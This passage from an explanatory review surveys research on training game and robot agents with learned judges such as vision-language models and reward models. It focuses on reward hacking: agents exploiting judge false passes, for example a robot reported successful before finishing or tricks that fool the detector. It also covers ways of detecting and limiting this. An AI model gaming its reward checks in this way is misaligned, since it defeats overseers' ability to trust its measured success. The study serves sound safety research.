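Here p is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the judge marked that instruction as satisfied. If the judge marked "climb a ladder" as satisfied at 60% of those steps, the reward for climbing the ladder falls from 1 to 0.4.

The researchers set the threshold using the scores of known successes, so they can decide in advance what share to miss. A threshold that 90% of those examples reach will miss about 10% of similar successes. A trained agent may succeed in ways that look different, so the actual share missed could be larger, and Huang and colleagues don't report it for the agents they trained. The second change treats frequent mistakes and frequent successes alike, which may explain why Pixl2R's score in Crafter was 10.7 with the first change alone but 8.0 with both.

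BiMI clearly improved the judge, but adding the improved judge to the novelty bonus did not always help. The combination did much better than the bonus alone in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in Minigrid, and worse in Crafter, where it scored 11.0 and the bonus alone scored 19.7.

A more recent study, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), made a prompted judge stricter by changing its instructions. It used Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, to reward simulated robot arms. In a task where the arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, the judge often reported success while the arm was still picking up the nut. During training, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The researchers could see this because they also had the simulator's record of true success, an independent check that played no part in producing the reward.

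Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's prompt before training begins. It works as follows.

1. Researchers collect a few demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments, and label the frames at which the task is complete.
2. A program cuts each demonstration off at every time step. This produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones.
3. A second model receives a demonstration, the current prompt and examples of the judge's mistakes, and suggests a new prompt.
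4. The program tests the new prompt on all the clips and keeps it if it scores better. It repeats this 100 times.

A prompt's score is its accuracy on unfinished clips plus 0.01 times its TPR. This weighting puts nearly all the emphasis on avoiding false passes, so a prompt that makes the judge fail every clip scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Searches that found such a prompt rarely went on to find a better one, so the researchers ran ten searches for each task and kept the best result.

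For a task in which the arm moves a can into a bin, the search changed the judge's error rates as follows.

| Prompt | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% | 87.0% |
| Optimised | 68.8% | 0% | 84.4% |

With the new prompt, the judge's balanced accuracy fell slightly, but the arm learned the task much better. This is good evidence that balanced accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a judge will be as a source of reward. The drawback was that the judge missed 31% of the successful clips. If it missed successes at that rate during training, the arm would need about 45% more of them to earn the same number of rewards. The miss rate may have been lower in training, because the judge gave its verdict only at the end of the episode, whereas some of the missed clips may have ended just after the arm finished.

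The FPR of zero is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers measured it on the same clips they used to choose the prompt. Those clips come from good demonstrations, so they show unfinished tasks but few of the odd failures an agent might discover during training. The training results are more convincing. On four other simulated tasks, the optimised prompts raised success rates by up to 40%, and on one of them the arm did almost as well as with ground-truth rewards. Training with two comparison judges, including one fine-tuned on a large amount of robot data, produced almost no successes. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the optimised judge did about as well as a hand-written success criterion.

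Being stricter doesn't help against every trick. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the TPR from 85% to 60% and the FPR for ordinary failures from 15% to 2%, but a convincing trick still passes 70% of the time instead of 80%. The average reward for the honest strategy that succeeds 60% of the time falls from 0.57 to about 0.37, while the trick's falls only from 0.80 to 0.70, so the trick's lead grows from 0.23 to 0.33. Raising the threshold works when the judge gives false passes lower scores than real successes, but it is less useful against a trick that looks more like success than clumsy successes do. The optimised prompts instead listed visible details for the judge to check, such as whether a mug was fully under the coffee machine.

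Experimenters can also tighten the standard gradually. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes Vision-R1, which rewards a model for marking the position of objects in images and requires closer overlap with the correct position as training proceeds. The model still earns reward for imprecise successes early on, and false negatives appear only when it can do better. A success detector that returns a score could use the same schedule, though the lenient early phase also gives the agent a chance to learn tricks that fool the detector.

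### Fresh labels during training

A fixed judge is trained only on the behaviour in its dataset. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind the OpenAI post, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed what can happen when the agent starts behaving in ways the dataset doesn't cover. They normally collected human comparisons throughout training and kept updating the reward model. As a test, they also trained reward models using only comparisons from the start of training, supplied by a program instead of a human.

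In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents trained with these frozen models learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attribute this to the model having captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent encounters change as it learns. A reward model trained on little skilful play might well give high reward for returning the ball but not for hitting a winning shot.

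New labels can correct this because training makes an exploit common enough to find easily. Before training, the overlapping pillow accounted for 2% of failures. If it later appears in 40% of the episodes that the judge passes, a person who watches ten of those episodes at random has a better than 99% chance of seeing it at least once. The experimenter can then label some examples as failures, retrain the judge and continue training the agent.

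Relabelling mainly takes human time, and the amount can be modest. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game, which took about five hours, and collected them less often as training went on. Relabelling doesn't have to increase false negatives, and it can reduce them if people also label new kinds of success. But if most of the new examples are failures with a pillow close to a candle, the retrained judge may start rejecting real touches too, so experimenters should add examples of both failures and successes. Relabelling also depends on people noticing the failure. With the robot hand, people were already giving feedback during training, and more of the same feedback would have reinforced the mistake.

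### Several judges and persistence rules

Another approach is to require more than one favourable verdict, either from several judges or from one judge applied to several consecutive clips. The second option is a persistence rule, under which a success must last for some time before it counts. If the errors are independent, combining three verdicts has the same effect in both cases. The figures below again assume a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% for each verdict.

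| Rule | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 85% | 15% |
| At least two of three | 94% | 6% |
| All three | 61% | 0.3% |

A majority vote lowers both error rates, while requiring unanimity removes nearly all false passes but rejects 39% of successes. But judges' errors on the same video are rarely independent, and in *FailBench* a vote among three strong models was only slightly more accurate than the best of them. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it reinforces any behaviour that all the judges pass. If all three judges wrongly pass the overlapping pillow, and each misses different real touches, requiring unanimity leaves the reward for the trick unchanged and reduces the reward for doing the task.

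Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of three reward models. They trained each model on a different random sample of the same human comparisons, so the models probably differed on unfamiliar behaviour but shared any mistake that was common in the labels. They also used disagreement between the models to choose which clips to show people, which is a sensible way to find gaps in what the models had learned, but in some tasks it worked less well than choosing clips at random. When they tested a single model, they also chose clips at random, so comparing that test with the full method doesn't isolate the benefit of using three models.

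Averaging the judges' scores misses fewer successes than requiring unanimity, but one very high score can still cause a false pass. Extra judges also increase the resources needed for training. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), which concerns text instructions, notes that adding a second judge to a scripted check takes extra memory and computation throughout training.

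The case for persistence rules in training rests mostly on arithmetic and on their use in evaluation, where *SIMA 2* requires some on-screen text to stay visible for several seconds. They should help against momentary errors. Under the any-clip rule that Du and colleagues used in the Playhouse, an agent passes the whole episode if the judge wrongly accepts a single clip. If the rule required three clips in a row, a pillow that briefly crossed in front of the candle would no longer earn a reward. But an agent that held the pillow there would still pass, and training might teach it to do that. A persistence rule also rejects real touches that last only half a second, so the agent would have to learn to hold the pillow in place for longer than anyone asked. It therefore suits end states, such as a ball on a bed, much better than brief events.

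An agent that is rewarded at every step while a success lasts has the same incentive as the arm that kept holding its brick. Rewarding the agent only once, after the success has lasted long enough, avoids this.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The remaining approach leaves the judge alone and limits how much the agent can change. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a common way to limit drift is to maximise

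expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the new policy and π₀ the starting one. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β controls how much this counts against the agent. The best policy under this rule uses each strategy with a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the agent starts by using the honest strategy, worth 0.57, in 20% of attempts, and the trick, worth 0.80, in 0.5%. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by about 10, from 1:40 to 1:4. With β = 0.05, it multiplies the ratio by about 100, making the trick 2.5 times as common as the honest strategy. Without any limit, the agent ends up using only the trick. An experimenter who doesn't know about the trick can't calculate the right value of β.

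This approach can affect learning much as missed successes would, even though it doesn't make the judge miss any. If the agent discovers a rare method that really succeeds 95% of the time, it earns about 0.82, and the limit holds that method back as much as it holds back the trick. The approach is better suited to refining an agent that is already competent than to training one that almost never succeeds at the start.

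*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a related method in the Playhouse. DeepMind's researchers first trained the agents to imitate human players, then kept training them on human recordings while the agents learned from the reward model. This pulls the agents towards what people do, so they are less likely to learn a trick that no human player uses. The paper mainly compares imitation alone with imitation plus reinforcement learning, which doesn't show how much exploitation of the reward model the continued imitation prevented.

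Demonstrations alone offer weaker protection. One training method that Gumbsch and colleagues used drew half of every training batch from demonstrations. Another let the agent choose between an imitation policy's action and its newly trained policy's action, based on which it predicted would bring more reward. With the original prompt, agents trained by either method could still perform much worse than those trained on ground-truth rewards. Neither method penalises the agent for departing from the demonstrations. In the second, the agent also learned its predictions from the judge's rewards, so a false pass could lead it to reject the imitation policy's action.

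## What agents trained on learned judges have shown

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts usually gets better scores from that judge. It may have become better at following instructions, or it may have learned to exploit the judge's errors. To tell which, experimenters need a score that is independent of the reward, so for each experiment it matters how the reward and the score were produced.

### Human marks in the Playhouse

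In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's researchers started with agents trained to imitate people. Human setters gave these agents instructions, and raters watched the recordings and marked moments when an agent made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a bedroom shelf, raters could give positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and negative marks for picking up a different object or knocking things over. The raters made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or 14 per episode.

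When people mark an episode, they compare one moment with an earlier moment in the same episode. Researchers more often ask people which of two attempts is better, but that is difficult with free-form play in the Playhouse, because two five-minute episodes may involve different rooms, instructions and conversations.

The reward model is called the inter-temporal Bradley–Terry (IBT) model. The original Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a utility, a number for how good it is, and assumes people are more likely to choose the option with the higher utility. The IBT model applies this idea to moments in an episode by learning a utility U(xₜ), where xₜ is all the images and dialogue up to time t.

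During training, the model computes the utility at an earlier and a later moment. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, depends on the marks between them:

- only positive marks: −ln σ(U(later) − U(earlier))
- only negative marks: −ln σ(U(earlier) − U(later))
- no marks: C × (U(later) − U(earlier))²

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and C sets how much the unmarked stretches count. Training skips pairs of moments that have both kinds of mark between them.

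Suppose a rater gives a positive mark when the agent picks up the duck. The loss is about 0.31 if the model's utility rises by 1 across that mark and about 1.31 if it falls by 1. Training therefore pushes utility up across positive marks and down across negative ones, and keeps it level where raters marked nothing.

The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

reward = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

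Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent gains nothing by repeatedly picking up the duck and dropping it, provided each drop lowers the utility as much as the pick-up raised it. It also earns nothing more by holding the duck, which avoids the problem of the simulated arm that held its Lego brick instead of stacking it.

People may judge a moment too narrowly, without considering what it leads to. If an agent has to take apart a crooked tower before it can build a straight one, raters may mark the dismantling as a mistake. The researchers warn that agents could then become less likely to undo work even when the goal requires it.

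The researchers also gave the reward model artificial failures. For about a third of the episodes, they replaced the instruction or the agent's reply with one from another episode, so that the instruction and the behaviour no longer matched. They also tried a simpler reward model that predicted the raters' marks directly. Agents trained on it did better than agents that only imitated people, but significantly worse than those trained on the IBT model.

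### Did the Playhouse agents really improve?

The researchers ran reinforcement learning in recreations of recorded episodes. The simulator restored the room and replayed the human setter's instructions and movements while the agent acted freely. The recorded setter couldn't answer questions or react to mistakes, so the agents had little chance to learn back-and-forth conversation. The agents also kept training on human play, and the researchers added a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed this penalty.

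The reward model's scores rose steadily during training, by similar amounts on training and held-out episodes. The agents had therefore not just memorised particular episodes. But the same model supplied the reward, so its scores can't rule out that the agents learned to exploit it.

The new agents also succeeded about twice as often as agents trained by imitation alone on the scripted Position task, which asks the agent to put one object next to another. They did better on the other five scripted tasks too. For the Standardised Test Suite (STS), the researchers chose 162 new scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to give difficult instructions. Annotators passed significantly more of the new agents' attempts than of the imitation agents'. In live evaluation, the new agents succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human rate, and finished tasks faster than the imitation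 agents.

The scripted tasks are a fully independent check, because they use the simulator's state and the agent never received their verdicts. The human scores are independent of the reward model's mistakes, but the people scoring may make the same mistakes as the raters who made the marks, such as thinking a pillow held in front of a candle is touching it. The scripted tasks don't test touching one object with another, so they wouldn't reveal that mistake.

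The researchers also trained agents with scripted rewards for six tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on the STS. The scripts probably made fewer mistakes than the reward model on the six tasks, but they covered only a small part of what people ask for, so the reward model was more useful for training agents to follow people's instructions.

Even an independent evaluation can miss a difference between agents if its tasks are too easy. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the recorded human setters with agents trained to imitate setters. The resulting solvers did as well as the others in live evaluation and on an older, easier set of STS scenarios, but significantly worse on the difficult set.

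### Two rounds of tower building

The researchers ran two rounds of training on tower-building tasks to see whether more feedback would keep improving an agent.

1. People asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked them.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on the marks and used it to train a new agent.
3. People gave the new agent tower-building instructions in another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked.
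4. The researchers retrained the reward model on both sets of marks and used it to train another agent.

Human annotators scored the agents on tower-building scenarios held out of training. The first-round agent outscored the imitation agent, and the second-round agent scored higher still, above human players.

These results show no sign of over-optimisation, but the experiment was not a hard test for it. Raters marked the first agent's behaviour before the second round began, so they had a chance to penalise any trick it had learned. The second agent also started from the imitation agent, so it did not directly inherit the first one's habits. The paper calls reward models of this kind "local" because they are useful only for behaviour close to what people have already rated. A harder test would keep one reward model fixed and train an agent against it for much longer, with people scoring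 the agent at regular intervals.

### A reward without human labels

Baumli and colleagues trained agents without human success labels, using CLIP as the judge. CLIP compared each image with the instruction and a fixed list of alternatives. Agents started with random behaviour and learned to find, lift and place objects in the Playhouse, or to open apps on a simulated Android phone. An episode ended as soon as CLIP judged it successful, so an agent could earn at most one reward per episode.

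The researchers also recorded the simulator's ground-truth reward, which the agents never received. It rose along with the CLIP reward in both environments but stayed lower. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, defining it as true reward falling while the CLIP reward keeps rising. This definition excludes cases where true reward merely stops improving.

The published curves show the CLIP reward during training but the ground-truth reward on goals that the agent did not train on, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure the judge's false passes. Part of the gap may come from the agent's difficulty with new goals. Testing on new goals also makes the improvement more impressive, because the agent had to do more than repeat practised tasks.

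In the Playhouse, larger CLIP judges were more accurate on recorded episodes, and agents trained on them earned more ground-truth reward. The comparison varied the judge and not the agent, so it is good evidence that a better judge helps. In the 2022 Playhouse study, by contrast, DeepMind enlarged the agent and the reward model together, so the benefit of a larger reward model is unclear.

By contrast, Gumbsch and colleagues' robot arm learned better from a judge with slightly lower balanced accuracy. Their new prompt greatly reduced false passes but increased missed successes, whereas the larger CLIP models offered a better trade-off between the two. Accuracy is probably a better guide to judges' usefulness when they make similar kinds of mistakes.

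Using the simulator as the independent check limits the experiment to instructions that a program can score, which are the ones where researchers least need a learned judge.

### SIMA 2's training on scripted verifiers

*SIMA 2*, from December 2025, describes two kinds of learning from reward. The agent's main training ended with reinforcement learning on scripted verifiers. Each task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked for success. To create many of these tasks, the team put people in random game states and asked them to explore and suggest things an agent could do. People also wrote questions and answers about screenshots, and the agent earned reward for answering correctly.

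The team scored the resulting agent with both scripted checks and human raters. The scripted checks resemble the verifiers that gave the reward, so an agent that had learned to trigger the verifiers without doing the task might also pass the checks. Human ratings are independent of such errors, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate on the human-rated tasks too. It is therefore unlikely that SIMA 2 had mostly learned to pass scripted checks without doing the tasks.

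This comparison doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed. SIMA 2 also differs from SIMA 1 in its underlying model and training data, and either could account for much of the gain. A fairer test would have people rate the same agent before and after the reinforcement learning.

### Self-improvement in ASKA

SIMA 2 can also learn without scripts. One Gemini model proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores the video using a rubric. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts. The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had left out of the main training.

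SIMA 2 began with a fixed set of tasks, including "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At first, it scored above the pass mark of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

Gemini produced both the reward and all of these scores. The results therefore show that the agent became much better at earning high scores from Gemini, but not how much it improved at the tasks themselves. If Gemini wrongly passed an agent for standing near a campfire that was still burning, training could reinforce that behaviour and raise the published score.

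The comparison with people has the same weakness. Gemini scored the human recordings too, but those players had not trained on its scores. The rubric also rewards directness, so a player who looked around before gathering berries might lose points even after completing the task. The agent could outscore people by avoiding detours, by succeeding more often or by exploiting Gemini's mistakes, and the average score doesn't distinguish between these.

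An agent may also pass every task without succeeding on every attempt, if each task's score is an average over several attempts. For example, five attempts scoring 90, 90, 90, 10 and 10 average 58, which is above the pass mark even though two failed.

A judge can overestimate agents' success and still rank them correctly. *ScaleEvals* (2026) describes a vision-language model that grades robots against lists of criteria. People who checked its grades found that it recognised 94.5% of the criteria the robots had met, but that only 66.7% of the criteria it marked as met were. Together with its overall accuracy of 90.7%, these figures imply that it marked about 25% of the criteria as met when the robots had met about 18%. Correcting the grades did not change the ranking of the robots' policies.

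This makes it more plausible that a rise as large as SIMA 2's reflects some real progress. But *ScaleEvals* used its grader to evaluate policies, not to train them. An agent trained on a judge's scores may benefit more from the judge's errors in later rounds than in earlier ones.

The SIMA 2 team could have checked whether training increased the share of false passes. It had already written scripted tests for ASKA and used them to compare SIMA 2 with SIMA 1, but it reports the fixed-task results as Gemini scores. It could also have asked its human raters to watch 50 attempts that Gemini passed in the first round and 50 that it passed in the last. If the raters rejected 5 of the early attempts and 20 of the late ones, for example, that would be strong evidence of an increase due to training.

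### Progress through the technology tree

The team then ran the full system in ASKA, where Gemini chose the tasks and was told to focus on skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. Gemini also had access to the agent's scores and could assign more practice at its weaker skills. The agent had trouble with ASKA's crafting menu at first but learned to use it after focused practice.

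People tested the self-improved agent by starting a new game and instructing it step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to unlock others. It got much further than either SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

This result is a partly independent check because the game, not Gemini, determines whether a player can craft an item or complete a building. An agent that had learned only to look successful would make little progress, so the result rules out the possibility that training on Gemini's scores taught the agent only to exploit the judge.

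The shelter result doesn't show how often Gemini's verdicts were right. An agent could learn to build a shelter from correct verdicts on that task, yet learn the wrong behavior on other tasks where Gemini mistook failures for successes. The result also doesn't confirm the scores on the fixed task set, because those came from a separate experiment. The people giving instructions could also have affected the outcome by repeating a request or breaking a difficult step into easier ones, and they may not have helped every agent equally.

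It is also unclear whether Gemini's scores caused the improvement. Practice in an unfamiliar game might help even if the scores were inaccurate, because the agent would train on more examples of the game's menus and objects. The team could test this by training one agent on Gemini's scores and another on the same attempts with the scores shuffled. If the first agent got much further through the technology tree, the improvement would be due to the scores.

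### Self-improvement in generated worlds

The SIMA 2 team repeated the process in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates an interactive world from a text description or an image. The tasks mostly involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team trained the agent in city environments, then tested it there and in natural environments it had not trained in.

Scores improved on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the new tasks, such as finding a red mushroom. The improvement on new tasks shows that the agent learned something more general than the layout of particular streets and shops.

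But Gemini also scored the new tasks, and an exploit can transfer to a new environment as easily as a skill can. Suppose Gemini tended to pass any video that ended with the target object in the middle of the screen, even if the object was far away. An agent that learned in a candy store to center the target without approaching it could do the same with a mushroom in a forest.

An independent check is also harder to arrange in Genie 3 than in ASKA. A conventional game like ASKA records where the player and the mushroom are, even if outsiders can't read that record. Genie 3 generates images from earlier images and actions, so it may have no such record. Human raters are the obvious alternative, and they should find most of these tasks easy to judge because the tasks involve going to a visible object.

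### Robots and Game Boy players in 2026

More recent experiments show that a judge's score can differ greatly from true success. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, mostly in simulators, with a vision-language model's estimates of progress as the only reward. The simulators' own rewards provided an independent check. The robots achieved a success rate of at least 50% on seven tasks with GPT-5 as the judge and on five with Gemini.

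The failures with these general-purpose judges were mainly reward hacking, where estimated progress was high but true success was low. The judges missed brief events, misread objects partly out of view, and gave credit when an object was only near its goal or aligned with it. Baumli and colleagues may have avoided the worst of this because their tasks were simpler or their training stopped early enough.

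Agents trained with the team's own judge, SOLE-R1, reached success rates of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks. The judge's training data included good demonstrations and many failed or interrupted attempts. The researchers made some of these attempts by adding random movements to simulated demonstrations, and others by running parts of real videos backwards. When they trained a version on good demonstrations with only simple reversals, reward hacking increased substantially. A judge trained on few near misses may fail to detect them when an agent produces them.

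When SOLE-R1 failed, it more often recognised that the robot had not succeeded but gave estimates too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. This still wastes training, but it is safer because the experimenter can see from the low score that something is wrong.

The published comparison may exaggerate the typical gap between estimated progress and true success. It uses the highest estimate in each attempt, so one mistaken frame can make an attempt look successful. SOLE-R1 also rewards the estimated level of progress at each step, whereas the Playhouse model rewards only changes in that level. If the researchers used the other judges' estimates in the same way as SOLE-R1's, a robot could keep earning reward by holding an object near its goal.

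These results can't be applied directly to SIMA 2. Its judge scored whole videos, and its agent could already follow many instructions before self-improvement began, while Schroeder and colleagues' robots started with random movements. But both projects used Gemini models as judges, so the robot results are a good reason to check the ASKA scores independently.

Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GameBoyWorlds*, tested a process closer to SIMA 2's. Their agent used the openly available model Gemma-4-31B to play Game Boy games from series including Pokémon, Zelda and Bomberman. It looked at the screen, proposed a task, attempted it and judged whether it had succeeded. If it judged the attempt successful, it returned to the starting point, pressed a few random buttons and tried again. The researchers then trained a model to imitate the practice attempts that the agent had judged successful.

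Programs that compare the screen with known images scored the agent on 500 separate tasks. Its average task completion fell from 40.7% before practice to 22.6% after. In Pokémon Red, one of the games the agent had practised, completion fell from 38.8% to 8.2%.

Ashok and colleagues suspect that the agent often misjudged its own success during practice. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those errors. Imitating a narrow set of attempts can damage a model's other abilities even when every attempt succeeded, and performance fell more in the games the agent had not practised. Training a second model only on attempts that a reliable program had passed would show how much of the fall came from the agent's misjudgments.

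SIMA 2 improved in ASKA while the Game Boy agent got much worse, even though an AI system proposed the tasks and judged the attempts in both projects. Different models, games and training methods could explain the difference. The scores also come from different sources, and Ashok and colleagues would not have discovered the decline if they had relied on the agent's own verdicts.

In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) used vision-language models to add rewards to existing game recordings, then trained an agent on them. Because the recordings are fixed, the agent can't produce new behaviour for the judge to misread during training. They report that the agent's behaviour changes with the amount of reward they ask it to obtain. This shows that the agent learned from the labels, but confirming that the labels were right requires a separate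 check.

*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* reports better results from using an unmodified vision-language model to verify success than from training a model to estimate rewards. This suggests that how researchers use a general-purpose judge matters, and that Schroeder and colleagues' results may not apply to every method.

*GTAGym* (2026) could make independent checks easier in commercial games. It builds tasks from a game's missions and scores them from the game engine's state, while the agent receives only screenshots. Researchers could train an agent there on a vision-language model's verdicts and track its true success throughout training, as Baumli and colleagues did in the Playhouse.

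### Who gave the reward and who scored the result

The table separates results that used different scores, because one training programme can have both independent and dependent evidence.

| Training | Source of reward | Source of score | Independent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playhouse, 2022 | Model of human marks | Scripts using simulator state | Yes | Improved on all six tasks |
| Playhouse, 2022 | Model of human marks | People, live and from recordings | Mostly; people may share mistakes | 89% success in live evaluation |
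| Baumli and colleagues | CLIP | Simulator state | Yes | Improved |
| *SIMA 2*, main training | Scripted verifiers | Similar scripts | Only partly | About twice SIMA 1's success rate |
| *SIMA 2*, main training | Scripted verifiers | Human raters | Yes | About twice SIMA 1's success rate |
| *SIMA 2*, fixed ASKA tasks | Gemini | Gemini | No | From under a quarter of tasks passed to all |
| *SIMA 2*, ASKA technology tree | Gemini | Progress in the game, with human instructions | Partly | Built a shelter within an hour |
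| *SIMA 2*, Genie 3 | Gemini | Gemini | No | Improved on most tasks, including new ones |
| Schroeder and colleagues, simulated robots | GPT-5 or Gemini | Simulator reward | Yes | Mostly failed, often through reward hacking |
| Schroeder and colleagues, simulated robots | SOLE-R1 | Simulator reward | Yes | Succeeded on many more tasks |
| Ashok and colleagues | The agent's own model | Programs comparing screen images | Yes | Fell from 40.7% to 22.6% |
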